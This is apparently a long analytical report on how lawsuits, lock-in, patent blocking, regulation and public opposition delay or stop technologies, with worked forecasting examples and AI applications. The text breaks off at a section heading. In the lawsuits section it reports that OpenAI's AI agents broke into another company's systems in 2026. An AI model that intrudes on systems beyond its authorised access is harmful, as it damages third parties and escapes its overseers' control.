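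Napster kept a central index of the songs its users offered, which let it block infringing files and gave courts a single point to shut down. File-sharing programs without a central index soon replaced it, and record companies found these much harder to stop. Legal music services also took over Napster's role. Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003, a new owner relaunched Napster as a paid service that October, and subscription services such as Spotify later gave listeners almost any song on demand.

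The injunction therefore ended one company and one design. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2000 that Napster would fail would have been badly wrong to predict that people would also stop getting music over the internet. The business model did change, since the services that lasted pay for their music.

### How often legal action ends a technology

The cases are collected below, along with the Vitek implants.

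| Technology | Main legal route | What stopped | What happened to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitek jaw joints | Damages | The company and its design | Other artificial jaw joints are in use |
| Medical implants in the 1990s | Suppliers' withdrawal | Some new development | Patenting recovered after a change of law |
| DTP vaccine | Threat of damages | Two of three American makers | It stayed on the market until better vaccines replaced it |
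| LYMErix | Threat of damages, together with weak demand | The product | No approved human Lyme vaccine by August 2026 |
| Napster | Injunction | The company and its free, centrally indexed service | Licensed services took over |

Like other lists of famous failures, these cases can't show how often legal action stops a technology. They still suggest that it rarely does so permanently, since even this selection of severe cases contains no clear example. LYMErix comes closest, but it also had few buyers and no routine recommendation. For a technology with several well-funded makers and strong demand, a few per cent seems a reasonable probability of a permanent legal stop, though this is a judgement. The probability of a delay of several years, or of the loss of a particular company, should be considerably larger.

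### The lawsuits against AI companies

American plaintiffs are now asking courts for remedies that range from payment for past copying to a halt in the development of new models.

The copyright cases are mostly about payment. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court held that this was not fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. ROSS had already closed in early 2021, saying the cost of the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. Lawyers went on to use AI search tools from other companies. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not decide whether companies may train chatbots on copyrighted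 text. Two judges in California found in 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, although one warned that such copying would often be illegal.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages could in theory have exceeded $70 billion. That would have threatened even a large company, but Anthropic paid the much smaller settlement and continued to sell its models.

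California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 to change how the company operates, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Because the complaint focuses on training and testing, and acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models, an order would probably affect new models more than those already released.

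Other states have asked for more. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

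The broadest request comes from a group of nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They sued under California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems.

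| Case | Remedy | Position in November 2026 | Developers directly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's owner against ROSS | Copyright remedies | Appeals court rejected fair use | One, already closed |
| Authors against Anthropic | Damages | Settled for $1.5 billion | One |
| California against OpenAI | Injunction, penalties and surrender of profits | Filed | One |
| Florida against OpenAI | Outside oversight of new models | Request pending | One |
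| Eight states against OpenAI | Penalties and limits on self-improving models | Filed in October | One |
| Nonprofits against five companies | Halt to new models | Filed | Five |

Of these, only the nonprofits' suit could directly stop several leading developers at once. Even a complete victory would not apply to developers in other countries, and the request covers only new models, so people could keep using existing ones. A judge who agreed with the nonprofits might order specific safeguards instead of a halt. Napster's network closed 19 months after the record companies sued. At the same pace, an order against the five companies would take full effect in June 2028, although a judge can issue a temporary order much sooner.

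A ruling that training generative AI on copyrighted works is not fair use would be a different kind of common cause, affecting every company subject to American courts that had trained on such works without permission. But publishers and authors can usually gain more from payment than from a shutdown, so licences are more likely. Large companies could afford them more easily than small ones.

Suppliers could also withdraw, as they did from implants. Galasso and Luo say this may happen in AI and robotics, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are small companies that would go bankrupt before paying large claims. A chip maker that earns much of its revenue from AI has little reason to leave. A general-purpose model developer that supplies a start-up making, say, a diagnostic tool is in a position more like DuPont's. If the start-up brings in little revenue and a lot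 of legal risk, the developer may refuse to supply it. Forecasts for AI in medicine or other high-liability uses should therefore allow more for legal risk than forecasts for the release of the underlying model.

The size of the allowance also depends on whether the question is about one company or any company. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance, leaving lawsuits aside, that at least one developer will release a demonstrated capability by the end of 2027. The forecaster sees a 10% chance of a court order against all five companies and a 30% chance that such an order would survive appeal and last until the closing date, or 3% overall. If developers outside the case would still have a 20% chance of releasing the capability, the forecast falls by about two points, to 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.2, or about 88%. For OpenAI alone, which faces several suits, the forecaster might start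 at 80% and allow a 10% chance that some order delays the release past the closing date. That lowers the forecast by eight points, to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

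## Incumbents, standards and lock-in

A funded, working technology that faces no lawsuits can still lose to one that people already use. Economists call this lock-in when the established technology persists because no single user would gain enough to justify switching. A new technology can also lose because it is inferior, and a forecaster can't tell the two cases apart from sales figures alone.

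### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because engineers fix faults, parts get cheaper and trained workers become easier to find. This is called increasing returns to adoption. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out what happens when two such technologies compete to replace an outdated one.

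His model has two types of user in equal numbers. R users naturally prefer A, and S users prefer B. Each user chooses once, when their old equipment wears out, and takes whichever technology has the higher payoff then. A technology's payoff is a base value plus an amount for each earlier adopter. Users arrive in random order, which represents the small historical events that an observer can't see.

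Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* illustrates the model with numbers. Before anyone has adopted either technology, an R user gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and an S user gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its payoff for both types.

| Earlier adopters of A and B | R user's payoff from A and B | S user's payoff from A and B | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
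| 0 and 0 | 10 and 8 | 8 and 10 | R takes A, S takes B |
| 40 and 30 | 14 and 11 | 12 and 13 | R takes A, S takes B |
| 70 and 50 | 17 and 13 | 15 and 15 | R takes A, S is indifferent |
| 80 and 50 | 18 and 13 | 16 and 15 | Both take A |

Once either technology leads by more than 20, everyone chooses it and its lead can only grow. Until then, A's lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. One technology is certain to break away eventually, after about 440 adoptions on average with these numbers, and each has an even chance of being the one that does. If S users preferred B by only 1 instead of 2, A would need about half the lead to break away and would win roughly two times in three.

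An observer who knew every payoff could therefore predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. A subsidy also has to come early, because the payment needed grows as the gap in adopters widens. At 80 adopters against 50, a payment of slightly more than 1 would bring S users back to B. At 180 against 50, the payment would have to exceed 11.

In this example neither technology is better for everyone, so the outcome is unpredictable but not clearly wasteful. Arthur later published a variant in which a better technology loses. At the start, everyone gets a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone else, because B's payoff stays at 4 while no one adopts it. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 after the same number.

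Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the economists who have criticised this theory most, replied that B may have an owner who would profit from getting people to adopt it. In the variant, the owner could pay the first 20 users about 63 in total to choose B, and charge the 91st user up to 21. This works only if the owner knows in advance how fast B will improve. Puffert answers that people seldom know this about a new product in an untested market.

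The model also doesn't apply to every technology. If the benefits of wider use level off, two technologies can share a market. Some technologies get worse with use, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. And B already has 50 users when lock-in begins in the table, so it has probably reached deployment before lock-in stops its diffusion. A technology that appears after lock-in may not get even a first user.

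### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys around 1870 largely to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. Later machines avoided jams in other ways, and some came with a keyboard that David considers more sensible. Yet between 1895 and 1905 their makers began to offer QWERTY as well.

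David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught on QWERTY from the start. Typists' skills had to match their employers' machines, so each QWERTY machine sold gave people more reason to learn the layout, and each trained typist gave employers more reason to buy the machines. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

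David argues that the keyboard layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s lost despite being better. He cites wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, argued that this evidence was worthless. Their shorter account in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes the Navy report, which they had tracked down. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak improved by 75%, and 18 who had further QWERTY training improved by 28%. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent and was then a naval officer, reportedly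 ran the experiment himself.

A government test in the 1950s by Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor, was better designed. Ten QWERTY typists retraining on Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who were practising on QWERTY. The groups were small, but an employer deciding whether to retrain staff has to make the same comparison.

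Other studies, based on hand and finger movements, put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Retraining takes about 100 hours. Even if those estimates are right, someone who types for 1,500 hours a year would save roughly 30 to 85 of them. The employer would need between 14 months and three and a half years to recover the retraining time, and would lose the benefit if the typist left.

Any loss from QWERTY is unproven and probably small. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, go further and call its supposed inefficiency a misconception. How QWERTY won is less settled. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing instruction. They say rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but give no evidence that any did so when it mattered. Early accidents may have decided which keyboard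 won, even if typists lost little as a result.

Experiments also give the theory little support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found that their laboratory markets never stayed with an inferior product. A laboratory market can't reproduce decades of accumulated skills and equipment, though, so the study is weaker evidence about industries such as nuclear power.

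### Light-water reactors

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water both to cool its core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use gas and graphite, or heavy water. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water came to dominate, despite a reputation as the inferior design, largely because the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines, adopted it early and developed it heavily. Light water had a long head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors.

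The American orders came too quickly for buyers to learn much. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) recounts how two manufacturers sold 14 early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. The low prices helped persuade other companies to order plants without a fixed price. Most of the country's plants were on order before anyone had real figures for building and running the first commercial ones. The manufacturers used below-cost prices to sell the design that was already ahead, before anyone knew whether it was better, whereas Liebowitz and Margolis expect sellers to use such prices to rescue a better technology.

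There is good evidence that early naval investment decided which reactor design prevailed, but weaker evidence that a better design lost, because no government gave the alternatives the same support. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades, had serious delays with the second generation, and then chose light water for its Sizewell B plant. France also abandoned gas-cooled reactors for light water. Light water already had years of operating experience by then, so these choices don't show which design would have won from an equal start.

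A forecaster in 1955 would have done better to ask who was paying for development than to compare reactor designs on paper. A forecast that the losing designs would never be deployed would have been wrong, since Canada still generates much of its nuclear power with heavy-water reactors.

### How common deliberate suppression is

A company can also deliberately keep a technology off the market by patenting it and refusing to use or license it. The survey by Walsh and colleagues is still the best guide to how often this happens. It found that 17% of triadic patents were unused at least partly to block rivals, and 3% were unused purely for that reason.

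The gap arises because most of these patents also had another reason for going unused. Inventors gave a pre-emptive reason for about 240 unused patents, and for all but 35 they also said that the owner might still use the invention, or that the technology or its market had failed. Neither a company nor the public loses much when the company holds on to a failed invention that might obstruct a competitor.

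Even the 3% figure overstates how often blocking leaves customers without a product. In the 1940s DuPont patented more than 200 substitutes for nylon. These patents protected nylon itself, which people could buy. But triadic patents probably under-represent blocking patents, as Walsh and colleagues acknowledge, and inventors may not know what their employers intended. For an ordinary patented technology, about 3% seems a reasonable starting probability that blocking alone will keep it unused, with 17% as a rough upper limit.

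The estimate should be higher when a large company owns the patent. Large firms held 41% of their unused patents at least partly to pre-empt rivals, compared with 24% for smaller firms. Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* (2026) reports research that matched about 1.4 million products to US patents and found a much weaker link between patents and new products at large firms. In the study's model, dominant firms often gain more from protecting their position than from selling the new invention. Blocking was also more common in slow-moving industries, at 45% of unused patents compared with 34% in fast-moving ones, presumably because a patent that protects an old product is worth little once the product is obsolete.

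### Telling lock-in from an inferior product

A calculation can separate the explanations. Let *g* be the yearly gain from the new technology when others use it too, *T* the years of use, *C* the one-time cost of switching, and *L* the yearly loss from incompatibility with people who keep the old technology.

- Gain from switching alone: (*g* − *L*)*T* − *C*
- Gain to each user if everyone switches: *gT* − *C*

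Lock-in keeps out a better technology when a user would lose by switching alone but gain if everyone switched. With *g* = 10, *L* = 8, *T* = 5 and *C* = 20, a user who switches alone loses 10, but if everyone switched, each would gain 30. If *g* is only 3, each user would lose 5 even if everyone switched, so it is sensible to keep the old technology although the new one is slightly better. If *g* is zero or negative, the new technology is no improvement.

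Nobody can usually measure all four quantities, but a forecaster can look at how different groups of users behave.

| What to examine | Points to lock-in | Points to an inferior product |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | Users switch and stay when someone else pays for the conversion | Users decline even a free conversion |
| Need for compatibility | People who work alone adopt it, and people who share files or parts do not | Neither group adopts it |
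| Control of distribution | It sells well wherever the incumbent does not control the sales channel | It sells badly through neutral channels too |
| Markets with no incumbent | New users choose it | New users choose the established type |

The last comparison is the most informative, since new users have no old equipment to convert, but truly empty markets are rare. Liebowitz and Margolis count the typewriter's spread abroad as one, because other countries adopted QWERTY with only small changes. Kay (2013) supports them in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finding that the foreign versions were efficient adaptations to local needs. Foreign buyers may still have been influenced by the American machines already on sale. Computers provide another partial test, because anyone can change the layout for free. Few people have chosen Dvorak, but most users had already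 learned QWERTY. Together, this evidence suggests that Dvorak's advantage was too small to matter.

### AI and customers' old systems

A company that wants to use an AI model often has to connect it to old software, retrain staff and change how people check each other's work. Suppose a model would save an insurer $1 million a year, but connecting it to the claims system would cost $4 million, and the insurer plans to replace that system in three years. Adopting now would lose the insurer money. A new insurer that could design its system around the model for an extra $500,000 would adopt at once. The older company will probably adopt the model when it replaces its system, so the forecaster should add about three years to the adoption lag but not change the estimated share of technologies that are never deployed.

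The delay can last longer when the parts of a system depend on one another. Most of the world's railways use a track gauge that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal wagons. The gauge has outlasted the early equipment because railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. Companies also replace software piece by piece, so an old data format can outlast the programs that first used it.

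Unlike the Dvorak keyboard, which required typists to retrain, AI models can be adapted to the old software that customers already use. Typewriter makers likewise adapted their machines to typists, because changing a keyboard was cheaper than retraining people. A model can operate some programs through the same screens that employees use, and it can write much of the code needed to connect it to old software. People can also give it instructions in ordinary language. Switching costs should therefore delay AI less than they delayed technologies that required customers to replace their equipment, though they will remain high where a mistake is expensive and staff must check every result.

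A company that controls distribution can speed the spread of AI models or block it. The supplier of a hospital's records system, for example, can add a model for every customer in one update, but it can also deny competing models access to the records. A forecast about one company's model should allow for this control more than a forecast about the capability should.

New firms come closest to showing how a capability would be adopted in a market with no incumbent. If they use it heavily for some task and established firms in the same trade do not, lock-in is the more likely reason for the difference. If neither group uses it, the capability probably isn't good enough yet or costs too much. Surveys of stalled corporate pilots can't distinguish between these explanations if they cover only established firms. New firms attract enthusiasts, so continued use after a year is better evidence than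 a first purchase.

### Rival architectures and training methods

Lock-in can also affect how developers build AI. Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture in which a mechanism called attention relates each piece of a text to the others. Transformers rely on large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. Transformers have also benefited from the increasing returns Arthur described. As more developers adopted them, chip makers and programmers tuned their hardware and software to the same operations, which made transformers even cheaper.

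Suppose a rival architecture needs 30% less computation than a transformer for the same quality, but today's chips run it at half the efficiency of a transformer. It costs 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as much to run. If engineers rewrite the low-level code and raise its relative efficiency to 80%, the cost falls to 0.7/0.8, or 87.5% of the transformer's. A developer spending $1 billion a year on computation would save $125 million a year, easily enough to pay for the rewriting. A university laboratory with the same idea could not justify the work, and might report that the architecture is slower.

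A forecaster should therefore ask for two comparisons, one at equal computation and one at equal cost on existing chips. An architecture that performs better at equal computation but worse at equal cost may be held back by lock-in, while one that performs worse in both comparisons is probably inferior, at least at the size tested. Testing at several sizes is more informative than testing at one, because a method can start behind and improve faster, as B does in Arthur's variant. A new training method needs the same comparisons, but developers may have to repeat many expensive experiments to find settings that suit it.

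The other signs suggest that this lock-in is weaker than it was for reactors. Customers send text to a model and get text back, so they don't need to know which architecture produced it. A few developers are large enough to pay for new software, or even new chips, and to keep much of the gain. Google designed its own AI chips and trains its main models on them. Developers can also switch gradually. In 2024, AI21 Labs released Jamba, a language model that combines transformer layers with state-space layers, a rival type whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text.

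Methods that need a different kind of chip face a much higher barrier. Their supporters have to finance the chip before there is software for it, and persuade programmers to write software before many people own the chip. Large graphics processors use too much power to compete in small battery-powered devices, so these devices are a fairer test of such methods than data centres are. If a method fails to win customers even in these devices, data-centre lock-in is a poor explanation for its failure.

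The effect of lock-in on a forecast depends on the question. The chips and tools built for transformers are a strong reason to lower the probability that a particular non-transformer architecture will be in wide use within three years, but they hardly affect the probability that a demonstrated capability will be released if a transformer already provides it.

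## Regulation and public opposition

Regulators, voters and scientists can hold back a technology even when customers want it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. The group has investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to test whether the vaccine works.

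### Three technologies held back

The table gives the estimates in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series of three case studies.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held it back | Means | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups | A taboo on publishing, little funding, campaigns against experiments | Since 1974; the taboo on publishing ended in 2006 |
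| Nuclear power, United States | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives or more a year | Local protesters and the federal regulator | Cancelled projects, ever stricter safety rules | Since 1964 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | About $3 billion and 1,100 lives a year, from closing half the plants | The government, after mass protests | A phase-out | Decided in 2011, completed in 2023 |
| Nuclear power, Italy | About €1.8 billion a year | Voters | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | Since 1987 |
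| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more worldwide | Research ethics boards | Slow or withheld approval | Boards since 1974; two to six months lost in the pandemic |

One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, at a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Only one or two papers on geoengineering appeared each year before 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo on the subject. By 2009 there were more than 50 a year. But both attempts to run outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023 failed. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which kept government funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against the experiments.

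The trillions in the table depend on the method working with tolerable side effects, which nobody has shown. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly.

For its American nuclear estimate, AI Impacts starts with an electricity market of about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. It assumes that a fifth of this could move from coal to nuclear power, and that nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal under different regulation. The direct saving would then be $16 billion a year (4 billion × 0.2 × $20). The case study also counts the costs of climate change and about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and the deaths avoided would fall to about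 2,000 a year. Coal supplied only 20% of American electricity by 2022, so nuclear power would now have to replace all of it to reach the higher figures.

AI Impacts estimates that a two-month challenge trial could have replaced the four-month trials that Pfizer and Moderna began in July 2020. This assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by then, although the case study estimates that preparation would take at least eight months. A team that started in mid-January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, would then have had results in mid-November, just as Pfizer published its own. The six-month estimate assumes that researchers could avoid this preparation by exposing volunteers directly to sick people, and AI Impacts calls it very speculative. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate study that estimates that challenge trials could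 have saved one to eight months.

Estimates of the lives each month would have saved also vary. Dividing the pandemic's total American deaths evenly over 25 months implies that having vaccines two months earlier would have saved about 100,000 lives. Comparing monthly deaths before and after vaccines became available implies only about 20,000.

Nuclear power is in wide use, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so opposition only limited the spread of these two technologies. Opposition to geoengineering prevented a demonstration. None of the three is therefore a demonstrated technology that nobody has deployed. The cases are weak evidence that opposition will stop a working technology from being used anywhere, and better evidence that it can keep one out of particular countries for decades.

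### How opposition works

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* infers from these cases that scientists seem to have the most influence while a technology is young. Few people work on it then, and officials defer to what they take to be the scientific consensus, so one respected researcher can change what is acceptable, as Crutzen did. But a norm among scientists does little to restrain people who don't need their approval. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* recounts. AI Impacts also doubts that a taboo would work on AI, because so many people have already built careers in it.

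Opponents of a technology can cite an accident or scandal for decades. Critics of nuclear power still bring up the 2011 Fukushima accident, and critics of challenge trials bring up the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men's syphilis untreated until 1972. AI Impacts can't tell how much such events cause opposition and how much they provide good arguments for people who were already opposed.

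Comparing Germany and France helps a little in judging when an accident will set a technology back. After Fukushima, where the Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants. France kept its own, which supply about 70% of its electricity. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and a government that included the Green Party had begun a phase-out years earlier. France's anti-nuclear protests had been much less successful. An accident probably sets a technology back most where organised opponents are ready to use it, so a forecaster should look for organised opposition as well as estimate the chance of an accident.

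Regulators may also refuse something that would be good for society, because people blame them for a bad approval but rarely for a refusal. Suppose an ethics board is reviewing a trial with a 95% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 5% chance of a harm of 400. The trial's expected value to society is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75. If the board gets all the blame for the harm but only 2% of the credit for the benefit, the trial's expected value to the board is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 400 = −18.1, and it will refuse. American ethics boards do not have to justify a refusal, and researchers cannot appeal it.

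Restricting deployment can also stop a technology from getting cheaper. Costs often fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage were 20%, the eightieth reactor would cost about half as much as the tenth (0.8³ ≈ 51%). An industry that has to stop at ten never gets this saving, and its high costs become another reason not to build. In the United States, however, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, which AI Impacts attributes to stricter rules, including changes made during construction. Geoengineering has a similar problem, because opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe but also oppose the experiments needed to show this.

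Technologies do not usually make up lost time after a restriction ends. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catching up. The closest example he found was the land speed record, which stalled during the Second World War and rose quickly when jet-powered cars arrived in the 1960s. Heninger also argues that temporary bans tend to be extended or only partly lifted, but some are short. Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and replaced the pause with strict guidelines the next year. Insulin made with the technique went on sale in 1982.

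### Whether anyone stood to gain

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that nobody could clearly capture the value of the technologies. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, at most 1% of the estimated worldwide benefit. An oil company would gain little and risk a backlash, and a coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which an electricity company can't charge for.

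The group's vaccine case study says that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by finishing two months earlier. The group's summary of the three cases says this is doubtful, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Governments had also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so some of the revenue might have arrived sooner without adding to the total.

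Even weak opposition could have stopped these technologies if nobody had much to gain from them, but the same opposition might fail against a company with a large profit at stake. Geoengineering may soon test this. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. As of 3 December, there was still no global decision on whether to use it (Kushnir, 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*).

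The doubt applies much less to AI companies, which charge customers directly for using their models. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that companies agree. The Bank of England expects the largest data-centre companies to issue about 30 times that sum in AI-related bonds in 2026. Competition may pass most of the value to customers, but even a small share would give AI companies a stronger incentive than anyone had in the three cases. Forecasters should therefore expect norms alone to restrain AI companies less than they restrained climate scientists. The doubt still applies to uses of AI that mainly benefit people who don't pay for them, such as early detection of epidemics.

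### Maas on technological restraint

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Maas also lists long delays. For example, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

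Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because abandoned projects leave few records and later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. This is plausible, but his list covers many causes besides concern about harm. The nuclear-powered aircraft was abandoned partly because of cost, and infighting among officials delayed India's nuclear weapons. By his own account, concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure was the real reason in only a few cases. Many of the projects also ended before any demonstration, so they aren't evidence of what happens to technologies that work.

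Maas is cautious about applying the record to AI. Restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weak or absent for AI. Heninger is more hopeful in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, because at several stages of the AI supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so regulators can focus on a few companies. Enforcement could still be difficult, since a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine.

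### Delay or never

Many people believe that someone will eventually build any technology if the incentives are strong enough. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a related but more careful claim, the technological completion conjecture. It states that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that general progress eventually makes even a neglected route to a capability so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

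Bostrom's conjecture does not depend on incentives and has no deadline. It concerns capabilities, which people can often obtain in more than one way. Bostrom adds that people may never use a capability they have. Italy's rejection of nuclear power is therefore not a counterexample, because Italy gets its electricity from other sources. Geoengineering is not a counterexample either, because someone may still develop it.

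In The Technium's *The Futility of Prohibition*, technology writer Kevin Kelly reports finding about 40 large-scale bans in 1,000 years and concludes that they are "in effect postponements". But his chart of how long bans last includes only those that have ended, which makes bans look shorter than they are. Suppose governments imposed ten bans 30 years ago, and four ended after an average of ten years while six are still in force. Kelly's method gives an average of ten years, although most of the bans have already lasted 30.

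Heninger says that most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, with much less for anything like 1,000. His view is compatible with Bostrom's. If a restriction has a 2% chance of ending in any given year, the chance that it has ended is 18% after 10 years, 64% after 50 and over 99.99% after 500. Someone could accept these numbers whether they believe that every restriction eventually fails or expect this one to outlast their career. For a forecast that closes in ten years, the relevant figure is 18%.

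American nuclear power may prove to have been delayed rather than stopped. Technology companies now support building new plants to supply their data centres, although the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that public opposition could still cause problems. Delay can also be valuable. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers a general halt to technology unrealistic but supports slowing particularly dangerous technologies so that protective ones can arrive first.

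### What a sample would need to give a rate

AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then chose promising examples. Because it picked cases that involved restraint, they prove that restraint is possible but can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Kelly's 40 bans have the same problem, since he doesn't count failed attempts to ban a technology.

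A sample that gave a rate would need:

- A list made before the outcomes were known. The reports of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995, might provide one, though it would favour technologies that were already controversial.
- A rule for including cases that ignores the outcome, such as a working demonstration, organised opposition, and a company or government that stood to gain at least a stated amount.
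- Similar technologies that faced no opposition, because some of the opposed ones would have failed anyway.
- Dated outcomes for each country, with undecided cases treated as censored.
- Enough cases. If opponents stopped 2 of 20 technologies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 30%. With 10 of 100, it would run from about 6% to 17%.

Without such a sample, forecasters have to estimate the effect of opposition by judgement, preferably one country at a time. Suppose a technology would have an 80% chance of deployment in each of two countries if nobody opposed it, and the chance of a lasting ban is 25% in one and 10% in the other. The chances of deployment are then 60% and 72%. If the two outcomes were independent, the chance of deployment in at least one country would be 89%, but a serious accident could lead both countries to ban the technology.

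## How demonstrated AI capabilities have spread so far

Lawsuits, debt and public opposition have not so far stopped people from using AI models. Alphabet's chief executive announced in October 2026 that the company's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The widely quoted statistic that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail is wrong, but the research behind it helps explain why chat assistants have spread much faster than AI tools made for a particular task.

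### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

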